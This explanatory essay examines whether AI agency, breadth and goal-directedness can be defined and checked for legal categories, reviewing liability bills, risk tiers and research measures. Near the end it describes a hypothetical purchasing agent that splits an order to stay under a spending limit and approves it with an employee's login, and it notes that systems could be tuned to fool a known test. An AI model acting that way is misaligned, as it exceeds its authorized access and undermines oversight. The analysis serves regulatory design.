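# Defining and verifying agency, narrowness and autonomy as legal categories for AI

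## Why a law would sort AI systems by agency and breadth

Artificial intelligence (AI) loosely refers to software that learns from data how to do a task, and AI products pose very different risks. For example, one product reads chest X-rays, while another takes a one-line request, works on a company's code for a day and releases the result. Lawmakers who want heavy rules for dangerous systems and light ones for the rest need a way to tell them apart, and some proposals would use agency and breadth. Agency is roughly how far a system pursues goals and acts without a person directing it, and breadth is how many kinds of task it can do. Systems low in both would form a favored category, a legal class with lighter duties or lower liability, because lawmakers think they are safer.

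An AI agent takes several steps toward a goal and acts through tools, such as a web browser or a payment account, with little human direction between steps. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, agents pose heightened risks because people find it harder to intervene before a failure does harm. Breadth matters because the more a system can produce, the less its developer can predict what others will do with it, and the more parties influence how it behaves. Garcia and Tursman, in a handbook on legal definitions of AI for the policy organization Aspen Digital, compare the difference between narrow and broad systems to that between a calculator and a general-purpose computer.

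### What a legal category does

A legal category decides who has duties, who is exempt and who must prove what. *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), a model bill from July 2026 written for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, illustrates all three. It would make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, which means they would pay even if nobody could show that they were careless. The duty falls on companies that have used more than 10^26 floating-point operations (elementary calculations) in a training run and that control a "frontier AI model". A model counts as one if it can work in at least two domains of human cognitive activity and could cause harm on the scale of a hundred deaths or more than a billion dollars of property damage. The act exempts ordinary users, as well as firms that deploy such a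 model or build it into a product, provided that those firms are independent of its developer.

An injured person would have to prove that the model caused the harm, but not anything about the developer's conduct. The Future of Life Institute (2026) defends this rule by arguing that victims cannot see the information about design, training and safety choices, which is held inside a few laboratories.

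Small choices of wording in such a bill greatly affect which systems it covers. The bill lists language and reasoning as separate domains, so almost any chatbot meets the two-domain threshold. It excludes from the term "high-capability AI model" any model that its maker designed and deployed exclusively for one well-defined task in a constrained setting. But it never defines that term, and its main liability clause refers to frontier AI models instead. A court would have to infer from the exclusion's position that it narrows the liability clause. Garcia and Tursman observe that companion terms such as "developer", "deployer" and "high-risk system" often do more than the definition of AI itself to determine who is covered and when duties begin.

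The bill does not consider agency. A developer gains nothing by showing that its model only answers questions, and cannot escape liability by arguing that the model acted autonomously. This is one way to avoid having to define agency, but it means the bill treats a broad model that could cause a catastrophe the same whether it runs unattended or under close supervision, so it gives developers no reason to prefer the supervised version.

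### Model, system and scaffold

A definition of agency or breadth has to specify what it applies to, and the obvious candidate is the model, the trained network that turns an input into an output. A language model takes in text and produces more text, and can do nothing else by itself. People use it through an AI system, which adds software, tools, permissions and an interface. Many systems also contain a scaffold, which is ordinary software that feeds the model's outputs back to it and carries out the actions those outputs name. Adding a scaffold is called wrapping. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) defines scaffolding more broadly, as any way of organizing calls to an AI system that helps it pursue goals, and states that it can make a model more agentic.

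Suppose two firms license the same language model. One uses it in a chat window to answer customers' questions about opening hours. The other puts it in a scaffold, connects it to an email account and a bank account, and has it run the purchasing department. A law that classifies models would put both firms in the same category, while one that classifies systems would probably regulate the first firm more lightly. The company that trained the model may not know how each firm uses it.

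Legal texts define the boundary between AI models and AI systems badly. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and gathered more than 80 definitions from governments, standards bodies and other organizations. They found both terms ambiguous and inconsistent, especially at the boundary between them. Most of the regulatory definitions descend from those of the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, whose drafters deliberately left liability aside. Legislators then used the wording to allocate legal obligations. Sun and colleagues propose a clearer distinction for today's neural networks. The model consists of the trained parameters (numbers set during training) and the architecture needed to run them. The system consists of one or more models, an interface for inputs and outputs, and the configuration that connects these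 with any other components.

Courts already have to distinguish AI applications from the models they are built on. In a Chinese case that Sun and colleagues discuss, the developers of the companion app AlienChat were convicted of producing obscene material. The court blamed them rather than the underlying model because parts they had added at the system level had drawn out the behavior.

Evidence about one system does not automatically apply to another. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) challenges the assumption that a bare model's answers show how an agent built on it will behave. The two differ in their inputs, outputs, interactions with their environment and internal processing, so a model that answers a question about theft well might still act differently when it has access to a bank account. The paper describes its evidence as preliminary and the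 question as open. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026) says that test results may depend substantially on how testers configure the system, so a test report should record the version, environment and procedure.

### Aguirre's proposal

The plainest attempt to base law on agency and breadth is *Keep the Future Human*, a March 2025 essay by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. Aguirre (2025) argues that the most acute dangers come from systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, which could replace people wholesale. He considers systems that lack at least one of these traits easier to manage, and thinks the law should push companies toward building them.

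The proposal relies mainly on liability. Creating or operating an AI system that is highly autonomous, general and capable would count as an "abnormally dangerous" activity, a legal class that already covers activities such as using explosives. Liability would be strict, and also joint and several, meaning that all the parties responsible for the system would be liable and would have to sort out their shares among themselves. Aguirre proposes this because fault is hard to trace in systems that nobody fully understands and that many companies helped to make. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or willful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases.

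A developer could avoid this regime's heavier liability by meeting the conditions of a safe harbor. Ordinary fault-based liability would then apply, so an injured person would have to show that someone did something wrong. Aguirre offers safe harbors for "weak", "narrow" and "passive" AI, for systems with a guarantee of safety and control, and for systems below a threshold of computing power, which serves as a rough stand-in for capability. A system needs to qualify for only one of these. Strict liability would not apply to a highly capable and general system if it were passive, or to a self-driving car, because it is narrow, though existing vehicle regulation would still cover the car.

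The essay also has a scheme of risk tiers that defines the same three properties slightly differently. The examples in the table are Aguirre's. GPT-4 is a language model OpenAI released in 2023, and o3 is a later OpenAI model. DeepMind made MuZero, which plays games, and AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures.

| Property | Safe harbor for systems that lack it | What makes a system "strong" in it | Strong | Not strong |
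|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | "Passive": very little ability to act or do complex multistep tasks unless a person is directly involved and in control, even after modest modification | Does many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without significant human oversight, or can easily be made to | Autonomous vehicles and robots, financial trading bots | GPT-4, image classifiers |
| Generality | "Narrow": a fixed and quite limited range of tasks, for which the developer specifically designed and trained it | Wide scope, success at tasks nobody deliberately trained it for, significant ability to learn new ones | GPT-4, MuZero | AlphaFold, autonomous vehicles, image generators |
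| Intelligence | "Weak": roughly, below human expert level at its intended tasks | Matches human experts at the tasks it does best (for a general model, across a broad range) | AlphaFold, MuZero, o3 | GPT-4, Siri |

The tiers come from counting the strong properties, with a cap on computing power at the top.

| Tier | Trigger | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three | Nothing | Nothing |
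| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on risk and use; possibly an approved safety case |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Approved safety case that bounds the risk of major harm, plus independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees bounded risk, plus requirements such as a kill switch nobody can remove |
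| RT-4 | Also above 10^27 operations in training, or 10^20 per second in use | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap | Prohibited on the same terms |

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. To claim a safe harbor, a developer would prepare a safety case, and a regulator, or an auditor credentialed by the regulator, would approve it. For the computing threshold, credible estimates of the amount of computing used would be enough. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, who has the relevant information. The developer would have to show that the system was passive, ideally before anything had gone wrong, so an injured person would not have to show that it was dangerously autonomous.

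The two sets of definitions do not quite match. "Weak" depends on the tasks the developer intends the system to do, while "strong" intelligence depends on whatever the model does best. A model that is sold as a homework helper but is also excellent at chemistry could therefore be weak for liability purposes and strong for the tiers.

The classifications are open to dispute too. Aguirre's lists rate AlphaFold as strong only in intelligence, which puts it in RT-1. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts AlphaFold's successor, AlphaFold 3, as general-purpose AI because people can adapt such models to a variety of tasks, and it puts image generators in the same class. If a regulator took that view, AlphaFold 3 would move to RT-2, which requires registration before training and independent audits before release. GPT-4 is also in RT-1, for its generality, although users had already wrapped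 it in AutoGPT, a scaffold that chained its calls together and gave it tools.

Aguirre would leave the exact definitions to standards written by consortia of companies, working with nonprofit groups and government agencies. The consortia would also write guidance on how regulators should grant safe harbors and how courts should treat a developer who never claimed one. Legislators could therefore clarify liability without waiting for detailed standards. He thinks outright bans need definitions as crisp as possible, but he expects many gray areas for powerful general systems that the law manages rather than bans.

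### What a good definition has to achieve

How much gray a definition can bear depends on what definitions are for. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, drew up six requirements from European Union and United States law and from good legislative practice:

- A definition must not be over-inclusive, catching cases that the law has no reason to regulate. In EU law this follows from proportionality: the Union may not do more than its objectives require.
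- It must not be under-inclusive, missing cases that the law is aimed at, or the law will be ineffective.
- It must be precise, so that one can determine clearly whether a given case falls under it.
- It must be understandable, at least in principle, to people without expert knowledge.
- It should be practicable. Officials and courts should be able to apply it with little effort and with the information they typically have.
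- It should be flexible enough to survive technical progress.

The US Constitution requires statutes to be precise and understandable. The Supreme Court held in 1926 that a statute violates due process if people of common intelligence must guess at its meaning. The EU counterpart is the principle of legal certainty. Schuett regards practicability and flexibility as good practice and does not claim that the list is complete.

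Aguirre's examples show how hard it is to avoid both over-inclusion and under-inclusion. MuZero plays board games and Atari, but it is strong in generality and intelligence, which puts it in RT-2, a tier above GPT-4. Game-playing programs are Schuett's usual example of AI that plainly needs no regulation, so the tier is over-inclusive. The tiers are also under-inclusive, because breadth and agency are poor indicators of how dangerous a system's subject is. Aguirre concedes in a footnote that an expert virology system should probably go in a higher tier even if it is narrow and passive.

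Schuett concluded that the term "artificial intelligence" is far too broad and too vague to define a law's scope. He advised lawmakers to start from the risks they want to reduce, then define scope by how a system is built, what it is used for and what it can do, preferably in combination. For example, a law might cover police use of facial recognition systems trained with a particular method. He considered definitions based on capabilities precise, because many capabilities are either present or absent, such as the ability to move physical objects. But such definitions are over-inclusive on their own, since a vending machine and an industrial robot both have that ability.

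Aguirre's triple test combines criteria in this sense, which does reduce over-inclusiveness. But autonomy and generality are matters of degree, unlike the ability to move objects. Schuett doubted that any definition of fully human-level generality could meet the requirements, because he expected it to be highly vague. The safe harbors make this vagueness a bigger problem, because a developer needs to qualify for only one and can base its case on the vaguest of the three terms.

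One reply is that courts deal with imprecise words all the time. Schuett answered that vagueness comes in degrees, and that leaving the problem to judges doesn't make it any easier to solve. That seems right, though judges may still be better placed to solve it for some laws.

### A rule or a standard

Lawyers know this as the choice between rules and standards. A speed limit of 30 miles an hour is a rule. A driver doing 32 on an empty road at noon breaks it, while one doing 29 past a school in thick fog does not, even though the second is more dangerous. But drivers know the limit in advance, and a radar gun can show whether they broke it. A duty to drive carefully is a standard. Under it, the second driver is at fault and the first is not, but neither can be sure what the duty required until a court has considered the weather, the traffic and the road. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow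 (1992) distinguishes the two by when they get their content, which is before people act for a rule and afterwards for a standard.

In Aguirre's proposal, the cap of 10^27 operations is a rule, while "narrow" and "passive" are standards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading general-purpose system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and a company spending that much will want to know its system's category before an accident. Advance approval of a safety case helps because an agency applies the standard early and gives the developer an answer, but the agency still has to decide what "quite limited" means.

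*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that regulation of the most capable general-purpose systems start mostly with broad principles under close oversight and move toward specific rules as knowledge grows. Specific rules are easier to enforce, but they soon go out of date and encourage box-ticking, and the risks are still poorly understood. This advice concerns duties, whereas a favored category is an exemption. A vague duty may lead a cautious company to do more than it must, but a vague exemption mainly benefits companies willing to claim it and wait for someone to object, because cautious companies cannot rely on it.

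It also matters who fills in the standard. Schuett and colleagues assume that developers' incentives diverge from the public interest and that regulators have limited expertise and access to information. If so, consortia of AI companies are an awkward choice to define "passive", even if nonprofit groups and agencies take part. In the United States, agencies' own readings of the law also carry less weight since the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision, which ended courts' deference to agencies on unclear statutes. Garcia and Tursman conclude that legislators now have to get consequential definitions right in the text of the law.

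A favored category for narrow or passive AI therefore depends on whether a statute can define words like "agent", "autonomous" and "narrow" precisely enough for a developer to know in advance whether its system qualifies. It also depends on whether a regulator can check that the developer has classified the system correctly.

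## Measuring goal-directedness

People use "agent" partly to mean something that pursues a goal. Goal-directedness is how well the pursuit of some objective explains a system's behavior. It is harder for a statute to limit and an inspector to check than a property like weight, because what counts as a good explanation depends partly on who needs it. Computer scientists have argued over the word "agent" for decades. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) quotes a 1995 complaint by the researchers Wooldridge and Jennings that the term was widely used but had no single accepted definition. More recently, researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities have tried to calculate goal-directedness rather than argue over definitions.

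### The intentional stance

Most of these calculations start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished several ways of predicting what a thing will do. We can take the physical stance and work from the laws of physics and the thing's construction. We can also take the intentional stance, which means treating it as a rational agent, working out what it would believe and want, and predicting that it will act accordingly. Dennett thought we are justified in saying that something has goals when this helps us predict what it will do. On this view, there is no further fact about its goals for an inspector to find inside it.

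Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, adapt three examples from Dennett. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground does not explain why it follows a parabola, whereas Newton's laws do. For a program that plays Go, the agent description is more useful. The program's mechanism is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot. A thermostat can be described about equally simply as a device (if the room is colder than the setting, start heating) or as an agent (keep the room close to the setting).

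A statute that regulated every system that pursues a goal would arguably cover thermostats. Changing the wording to "genuine goal" or "complex goal" would only shift the dispute to what "genuine" or "complex" means.

### Comparing agents with devices

Orseau and colleagues turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. An observer records what a system senses and does, then works out how probable that record would be under two hypotheses. If the system is a device, it follows some rule that maps inputs to outputs. If it is an agent, it picks the actions that best serve some goal, with occasional mistakes. Each hypothesis averages over many candidates, so the observer does not need to know the exact rule or goal. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, gives

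P(agent | behavior) = A / (A + D)

where A is the probability of the recorded behavior if the system is an agent, and D is its probability if the system is a device.

One experiment applied this test to a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four colored balloons. The device explanation assumed that the triangle reacted only to the cell in front of it and its own last move, which still allows more than 10^14 different rules. The agent explanation assumed that it was heading for one of the balloons. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the agent explanation was about 900 times as probable as the device explanation. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the device explanation was more than 200 million times as probable as the agent explanation. The triangle did not have to be efficient to count as an agent, and it still counted as one when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon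 that was 36 steps away.

These seemingly decisive odds depend heavily on the observer's assumptions. In one run, the triangle set off toward one balloon and then turned to another. The odds favor a device by about a trillion to one if the observer assumes that agents never change their minds, but they favor an agent by hundreds of trillions to one if the observer allows for changes of mind. In another run, the triangle turned whenever it met a wall, and the odds favored a device. A goal of avoiding walls could also explain this, but it was not among the four goals the observer considered.

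The result also depends on the observer's computing power. An observer with unlimited computing power could rewrite any agent explanation as a device explanation with a fixed amount of added complexity, so the evidence for agency could never grow beyond a certain point. Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence, calling their definition relative and its result a subjective probability.

### Changing the world to see what changes

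*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that agents are systems that would adapt their behavior if their actions influenced the world in a different way. According to the paper, watching a system isn't enough to tell whether it is an agent. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water perfectly, so an observer who looks only at results might take it for an agent. But the rock would stay as it is if someone widened the pipe. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit would change the price if it learned that customers had become more price-sensitive.

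Their running example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, which can step left or right. Ice makes it slip the opposite way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right nine times out of ten. Stepping right gets the cheese 70% of the time and stepping left 30%, so a mouse that wants cheese steps right. The experimenter then does the following:

1. Put the cheese mostly on the left, over enough trials for the mouse to learn this. If the mouse starts stepping left, the cheese's location affects how it decides.
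2. Make the ice reverse most steps, and again see whether the mouse changes its choice.
3. Make the mouse's position irrelevant to whether it gets the cheese. If it stops adapting to the ice, it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese.
4. Cut the mouse's choice off from all its effects. If the choice still changes with the cheese's location, then something other than the consequences is driving it.

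Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure finds every decision and goal in a system, given five assumptions. One is that agents always choose optimally. Another is that the experimenter can change any part of the environment to work in any way, which an inspector could do in a simulator but not in a hospital.

The answer also depends on what counts as the system. Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, so by this test the thermostat is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the heater, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues likewise conclude that, for most systems that learn by trial and error from rewards, the training process is an agent but the finished product generally isn't, because its parameters no longer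 change. For many purposes, they consider the relevant system to include the process that created it, but a law about finished products would need to test the product alone.

Sometimes an inspector would also need training records, because two systems with identical design diagrams could get different results on this test. For example, a recommender might choose content to maximize the clicks that a model of the user predicts. If the developers fitted that model to data on how earlier users reacted to recommendations, the recommender's behavior adapts to the way content changes people's opinions, so by this test it is influencing those opinions in a goal-directed way. If the developers obtained the predictions by some other method, it may not be.

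### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

Kenton and colleagues' test gives only a yes-or-no result, but a law that distinguishes degrees of agency needs a scale. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes one, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG measures how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random.

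To calculate it, one first picks the decisions to examine and a utility function U, which gives each outcome a number for how well it serves the supposed goal. For every level of success that is possible, one then constructs the most random behavior that achieves it. ("Entropy" is a measure of randomness, and using the most random behavior avoids assuming anything beyond the level of success.) These behaviors range from perfect play through pure chance to perfect failure, so a clumsy agent can still count as an agent. Finally, one finds the behavior in this range that best predicts what the system does, and subtracts the score that pure guessing would get:

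MEG(π, U) = max over m of E[ Σ ( log m(d | s) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here π is the system's actual behavior, m is one of the constructed behaviors, and m(d | s) is the probability that m assigns to decision d in situation s. The number of options is n. The sum runs over all decisions, E is the average over what the system actually does, and the logarithms are natural.

MacDermott and colleagues also give the example of a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right and goes toward it 80% of the time. The constructed behavior that best predicts the mouse's choices also goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, so its average log probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or about −0.50. For random guessing, the average is log ½, or about −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness score.

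A system that makes one decision and always chooses the better of two options scores log 1 − log ½ = log 2, about 0.69, and one that chooses at random scores 0. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because MEG counts consistent failure as a sign of purpose. MacDermott and colleagues explain how to make such scores negative.

Scores add up across decisions, so one choice between two options can score at most 0.69, while ten such choices can score up to 6.9. A legal threshold would therefore be meaningless unless it also specified the number of decisions and options. If the goal is unknown, one can search a large family of utility functions for the one that gives the highest score.

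MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a simulated 4-by-10 grid with a cliff along the top and a wind that sometimes pushes the agent toward it. They first measured the MEG of an agent that played perfectly as they made the target larger, then of an agent that sometimes moved at random.

| Behavior in CliffWorld | Score for the goal the researchers set | Highest score found by searching for a goal |
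|---|---|---|
| Perfect play, target of 1 square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| Perfect play, target of 2 squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| Perfect play, target of 3 squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| Perfect play, target of 4 squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |
| Random a tenth of the time | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| Random half the time | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| Random nine tenths of the time | 0.008 | 0.09 |

Perfect play scores lower when the target is larger because more routes succeed, so reaching the target is weaker evidence that the traveler was aiming for it. The search still gives high scores because the traveler always heads for the nearest target squares, and a goal that includes only those squares predicts its path well. The score of 2.4 is probably the most worrying for a regulator, because a developer might be able to cut a system's score sharply by adding a little randomness, which would not obviously make the system safer.

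### Tests on language models

MEG is of little use for a chatbot's text. Any system that always gives the same output in the same situation gets the maximum score for the goal of producing exactly that output, so MacDermott and colleagues don't recommend scoring a language model against its own words. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured something different, which is whether a model uses the abilities it has on the task it is given. Their score is

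GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

Suppose random stacking gives towers of 15 cm, a model's skills should allow 17 cm, and it builds towers of 16.5 cm. The model scores 0.75 because it achieves 1.5 cm of the possible 2 cm improvement over random stacking. A weak model that fully uses its skills can score 1, which is higher than the score of a strong model that does not.

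The researchers gave eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic a simulated set of three to five blocks, whose heights the models could measure only roughly. One task was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, and another was to divide all the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. A third added random interference and distracting text to the building, and the fourth combined the other three. Each model did each task 30 times for each number of blocks. The researchers also tested each model's component skills separately, such as estimating one block's height, and used the results to simulate how well it would do the tasks if it fully used its abilities.

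Most models scored below 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement, but no better than the others when it also had to plan one. The models ranked in roughly the same order from task to task, which suggests that the score reflects something stable about each model.

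These models are now old, but a more lasting problem with using the measure as a legal test is that diligent systems get high scores. A score of 1 means that a system tries hard at its assigned task, which most customers would want. The measure does not cover goals that nobody assigned, as Everitt and colleagues point out. The score also depends on the instructions. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, so whoever writes the instructions partly controls the score.

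In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that behavior alone cannot settle whether a system pursues a goal. A system may pursue a goal and fail because it is incompetent, and one with a harmful goal may behave well for as long as that is useful. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, find its way through grids of different sizes. 97% of its moves were optimal at the smallest size and 79% at the largest. Rotating or mirroring the grids made no significant difference.

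The same researchers then added keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key in every run. When they removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves went toward the key. This experiment comes close to the test Kenton and colleagues propose, because the researchers changed what an action achieves and checked whether the model's behavior changed. It mostly did, but the model's remaining tendency to go toward the key is unexplained. Arghal and colleagues guess that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

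They also trained small classifiers, called probes, to reconstruct a map of the grid from the numbers that the model computes while processing it. The maps were right for roughly 70% of squares. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one, so many apparent lapses in pursuing the goal may have been mistakes about where things were. But simple changes to those internal numbers did not reliably change the model's moves, so it is unclear whether the model uses the information that the probes extract.

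### Whose frame of reference?

Every measure so far needs someone to choose something in advance, such as a list of goals or a set of variables. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that no improvement will remove this need. They begin with an account of agency that has four conditions, and claim that a choice lies behind each:

- An agent has a boundary. When a person uses a stick, one can count the stick as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. One can likewise draw the line around a whole neural network or only its last few layers.
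- An agent is the source of its own actions. A bird flaps its wings, whereas a wrecking ball knocks over a wall. But what causes what in a model depends on which variables the modeler put in, as Kenton and colleagues concede about their own test.
- An agent has a goal. Some goal fits any behavior, however. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees might have the goal of setting it to 20 degrees, and a goal that rates all outcomes equally is consistent with everything.
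- An agent adapts. One can call any change of output an adaptation, or one can call a system fixed because it always responds to the same input in the same way.

A system is an agent only if it meets all four conditions, so any measurement of agency depends on the frame of reference in which these choices are made.

The argument is informal, and Abel and colleagues leave a proof to later work. Its premise about goals is also less damaging than it first appears, because a goal that rates all outcomes equally predicts nothing and so has a MEG score of 0. That score depends on adopting MEG's conventions, which is Abel and colleagues' point, but it shows that some conventions do better than others. The weakest step is the inference that the choice of frame is arbitrary because someone must make it. They do not know which principles should guide that choice in general, but a regulator has a narrower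 problem. Its purpose is to prevent harm, so it can reject a frame in which rocks are agents because that frame does not help it do so.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, review the measures and conclude that none is objective. They think some of their puzzle cases are easy to fix. For example, if the grid contains no cheese, wandering is as good a way of pursuing cheese as any other. MEG is 0 here, which seems acceptable.

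It is hard to tell from behavior how specific a goal is. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece, any piece, a piece right now, or just to stop being hungry. In a bare grid, these goals all lead to the same behavior. Similarly, a sales agent might aim at satisfied customers or at sales by any means, and these goals would lead to different behavior only in situations that a test might not include.

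MEG is also hard to apply when other agents are present, because it treats the system as the only decision-maker in its surroundings. If two mice compete for the cheese and watch each other, the best move for each depends on the other's strategy. Game theory can handle this, but it requires assumptions about what the mice know and whether they cooperate, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. The same problem arises with AI agents that trade or negotiate with each other.

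Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside a system helps, because this assumes that a goal leaves a recognizable trace. They are responding to Xu and Rivera's *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024). Xu and Rivera trained versions of Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta, with feedback on either all of each example or only a small part of it. They treated sparse feedback as a proxy for goal-directedness, on the theory that sparse rewards favor planning ahead. A classifier could use the versions' internal activity to tell them apart, even on a second set of math problems. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that different systems can implement the same goal in very different ways, and that part of a goal may lie outside the system. For example, a mouse might find cheese by looking for something yellow, without representing cheese at all.

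They support this with an experiment on up to 1,000 small networks, each of which had learned one of two tasks. A classifier given the networks' raw parameters did no better than chance at identifying which task each had learned. This is weaker evidence than they suggest, because Xu and Rivera had used activity, which may be much easier to read than parameters. Arghal and colleagues later recovered the approximate location of a goal from a model's activity. Even so, knowing where a model represents the goal to be does not establish that its behavior is directed at reaching it.

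### Measures that rest on a convention

One can accept most of these objections and still use the measures. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to treating them as tools if users state their assumptions and apply the measures only where those assumptions hold. Law often relies on measures of this kind. Speed, for example, depends on the frame of reference. A car doing 30 miles an hour along a street is doing zero relative to its driver and about 67,000 relative to the sun. Courts have no trouble with this because everyone takes a speed limit to mean speed relative to the road.

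The convention of measuring a car's speed relative to the road works because drivers cannot choose a frame of reference that suits them, two radar guns give about the same reading, and this speed strongly affects how badly a crash hurts people. A convention for measuring goal-directedness would have to specify which goals to test for, what counts as part of the system, and what environment to test it in. It is not obvious who should make those choices.

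If developers list the goals, they can leave out the awkward ones, and MacDermott and colleagues warn that a score may be misleadingly low when nobody thought to measure the relevant outcome. If the list can include any goal at all, every system with fixed responses gets the maximum score. A regulator should therefore probably write the list and name legally relevant outcomes, such as acquiring money, gaining access to other computers or avoiding shutdown. A low score would then mean only that the tests had found no evidence of those goals.

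The system's boundary is easier to set, since a regulator can require testing of the whole AI system as sold, including its scaffold and tools. It should do so because a system can be an agent even when none of its parts is one on its own. Kenton and colleagues describe a common design in which one component chooses actions and another advises it by predicting rewards. The component that acts responds only to the advice when considered alone, but the two together act to influence the world. A developer that could certify its components separately might get an agent approved as a set of harmless parts.

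The test environment is the hardest part of the measurement to settle. A system's MEG score depends on the situations it encounters, so two nearly identical systems can get very different scores if one early choice leads them into different situations. A regulator could fix a standard set of tests, as regulators do for car emissions. But Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected the emissions test and cleaned up the exhaust only during it, and an AI developer would have similar reasons to tune its system to a known test.

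Speed is worth measuring because it is linked to harm, and even a good convention for measuring goal-directedness would lack that link. None of these experiments checked whether systems with higher scores do more damage. Xu and Rivera came closest, finding that in small simulated decision problems, behavior they rated as more goal-directed tended to keep more options open, which earlier research had linked to seeking power.

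### A thermostat, a chess engine and a language model

The table applies the four accounts to three familiar systems. Orseau et al. and Kenton et al. discuss the thermostat themselves, and most of the other entries follow from the definitions.

| Account | Thermostat | Chess engine | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orseau and colleagues | Close to even odds | Agent, because "it wants to win" is much simpler than the mechanism | Depends on which goals the observer considers |
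| Kenton and colleagues | Not an agent alone, but an agent together with its design process | Depends on whether it can take account of changed rules | An agent where it learns from its prompt that its actions have new effects, and adjusts |
| MacDermott and colleagues | At most 0.69 per on-off decision | At most 3.4 per move with 30 legal moves | Depends on the outcome chosen; uninformative for its own text |
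| Everitt and colleagues | About 1, if it does all it can with its one sensor and switch | 1 if it plays as well as it can | Below 1 for most of the 2025 models |

Everitt and colleagues' measure rates a thermostat as more goal-directed than most of the language models they tested. This is reasonable for a measure of effort, but it would be absurd in a law about dangerous AI. A chess engine is harmless but scores high on nearly every account of goal-directedness, so a threshold that covered capable agents would probably cover it too. Aguirre's tiers similarly place the game-playing MuZero above GPT-4.

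The chess engine also illustrates the boundary problem. Many engines search through possible moves using a coded version of the rules. If someone changes the rules and updates that code, the engine will play differently. Whether this counts as adapting depends on whether the code is part of the engine or part of its surroundings.

The accounts differ most on language models, the case lawmakers care about most. A language model's parameters are fixed after training, like those of the finished products that Kenton and colleagues exclude. But a model that reads in its prompt that a button now deletes files instead of saving them can stop pressing it. It has few chances to show this ability in a chat window and many in a scaffold that reports the results of each action, so a verdict on goal-directedness applies to the whole system, not to the model alone.

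### What a statute could borrow

A statute should not borrow a numerical threshold. The scores depend on too many choices, and nobody has shown what level is dangerous.

Kenton and colleagues' idea of intervening is more useful. An inspector could name an outcome, change the test environment so that the system's usual action no longer produces it, and see whether the system finds another way. Suppose the inspector asks an AI purchasing system to order a part, then makes the supplier's website reject the order. One system might report the failure and stop. Another might try a different supplier, split the order to stay under a spending limit, and then use an employee's login to approve it. The second system is pursuing the outcome in the sense that matters to a regulator, whether or not one accepts Dennett's view.

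Persistence in this test is good evidence that a system is not passive, but giving up is only weak evidence that it is passive, because the system may have lacked the ability to continue or a line in its instructions may have discouraged it. A regulator could therefore use the test to reject a developer's claim to lighter treatment, but the developer could not use it to prove the claim. This would be a particular problem for anyone building the kind of AI that Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, has called for, which has no goals, because they would have to show that goals are absent.

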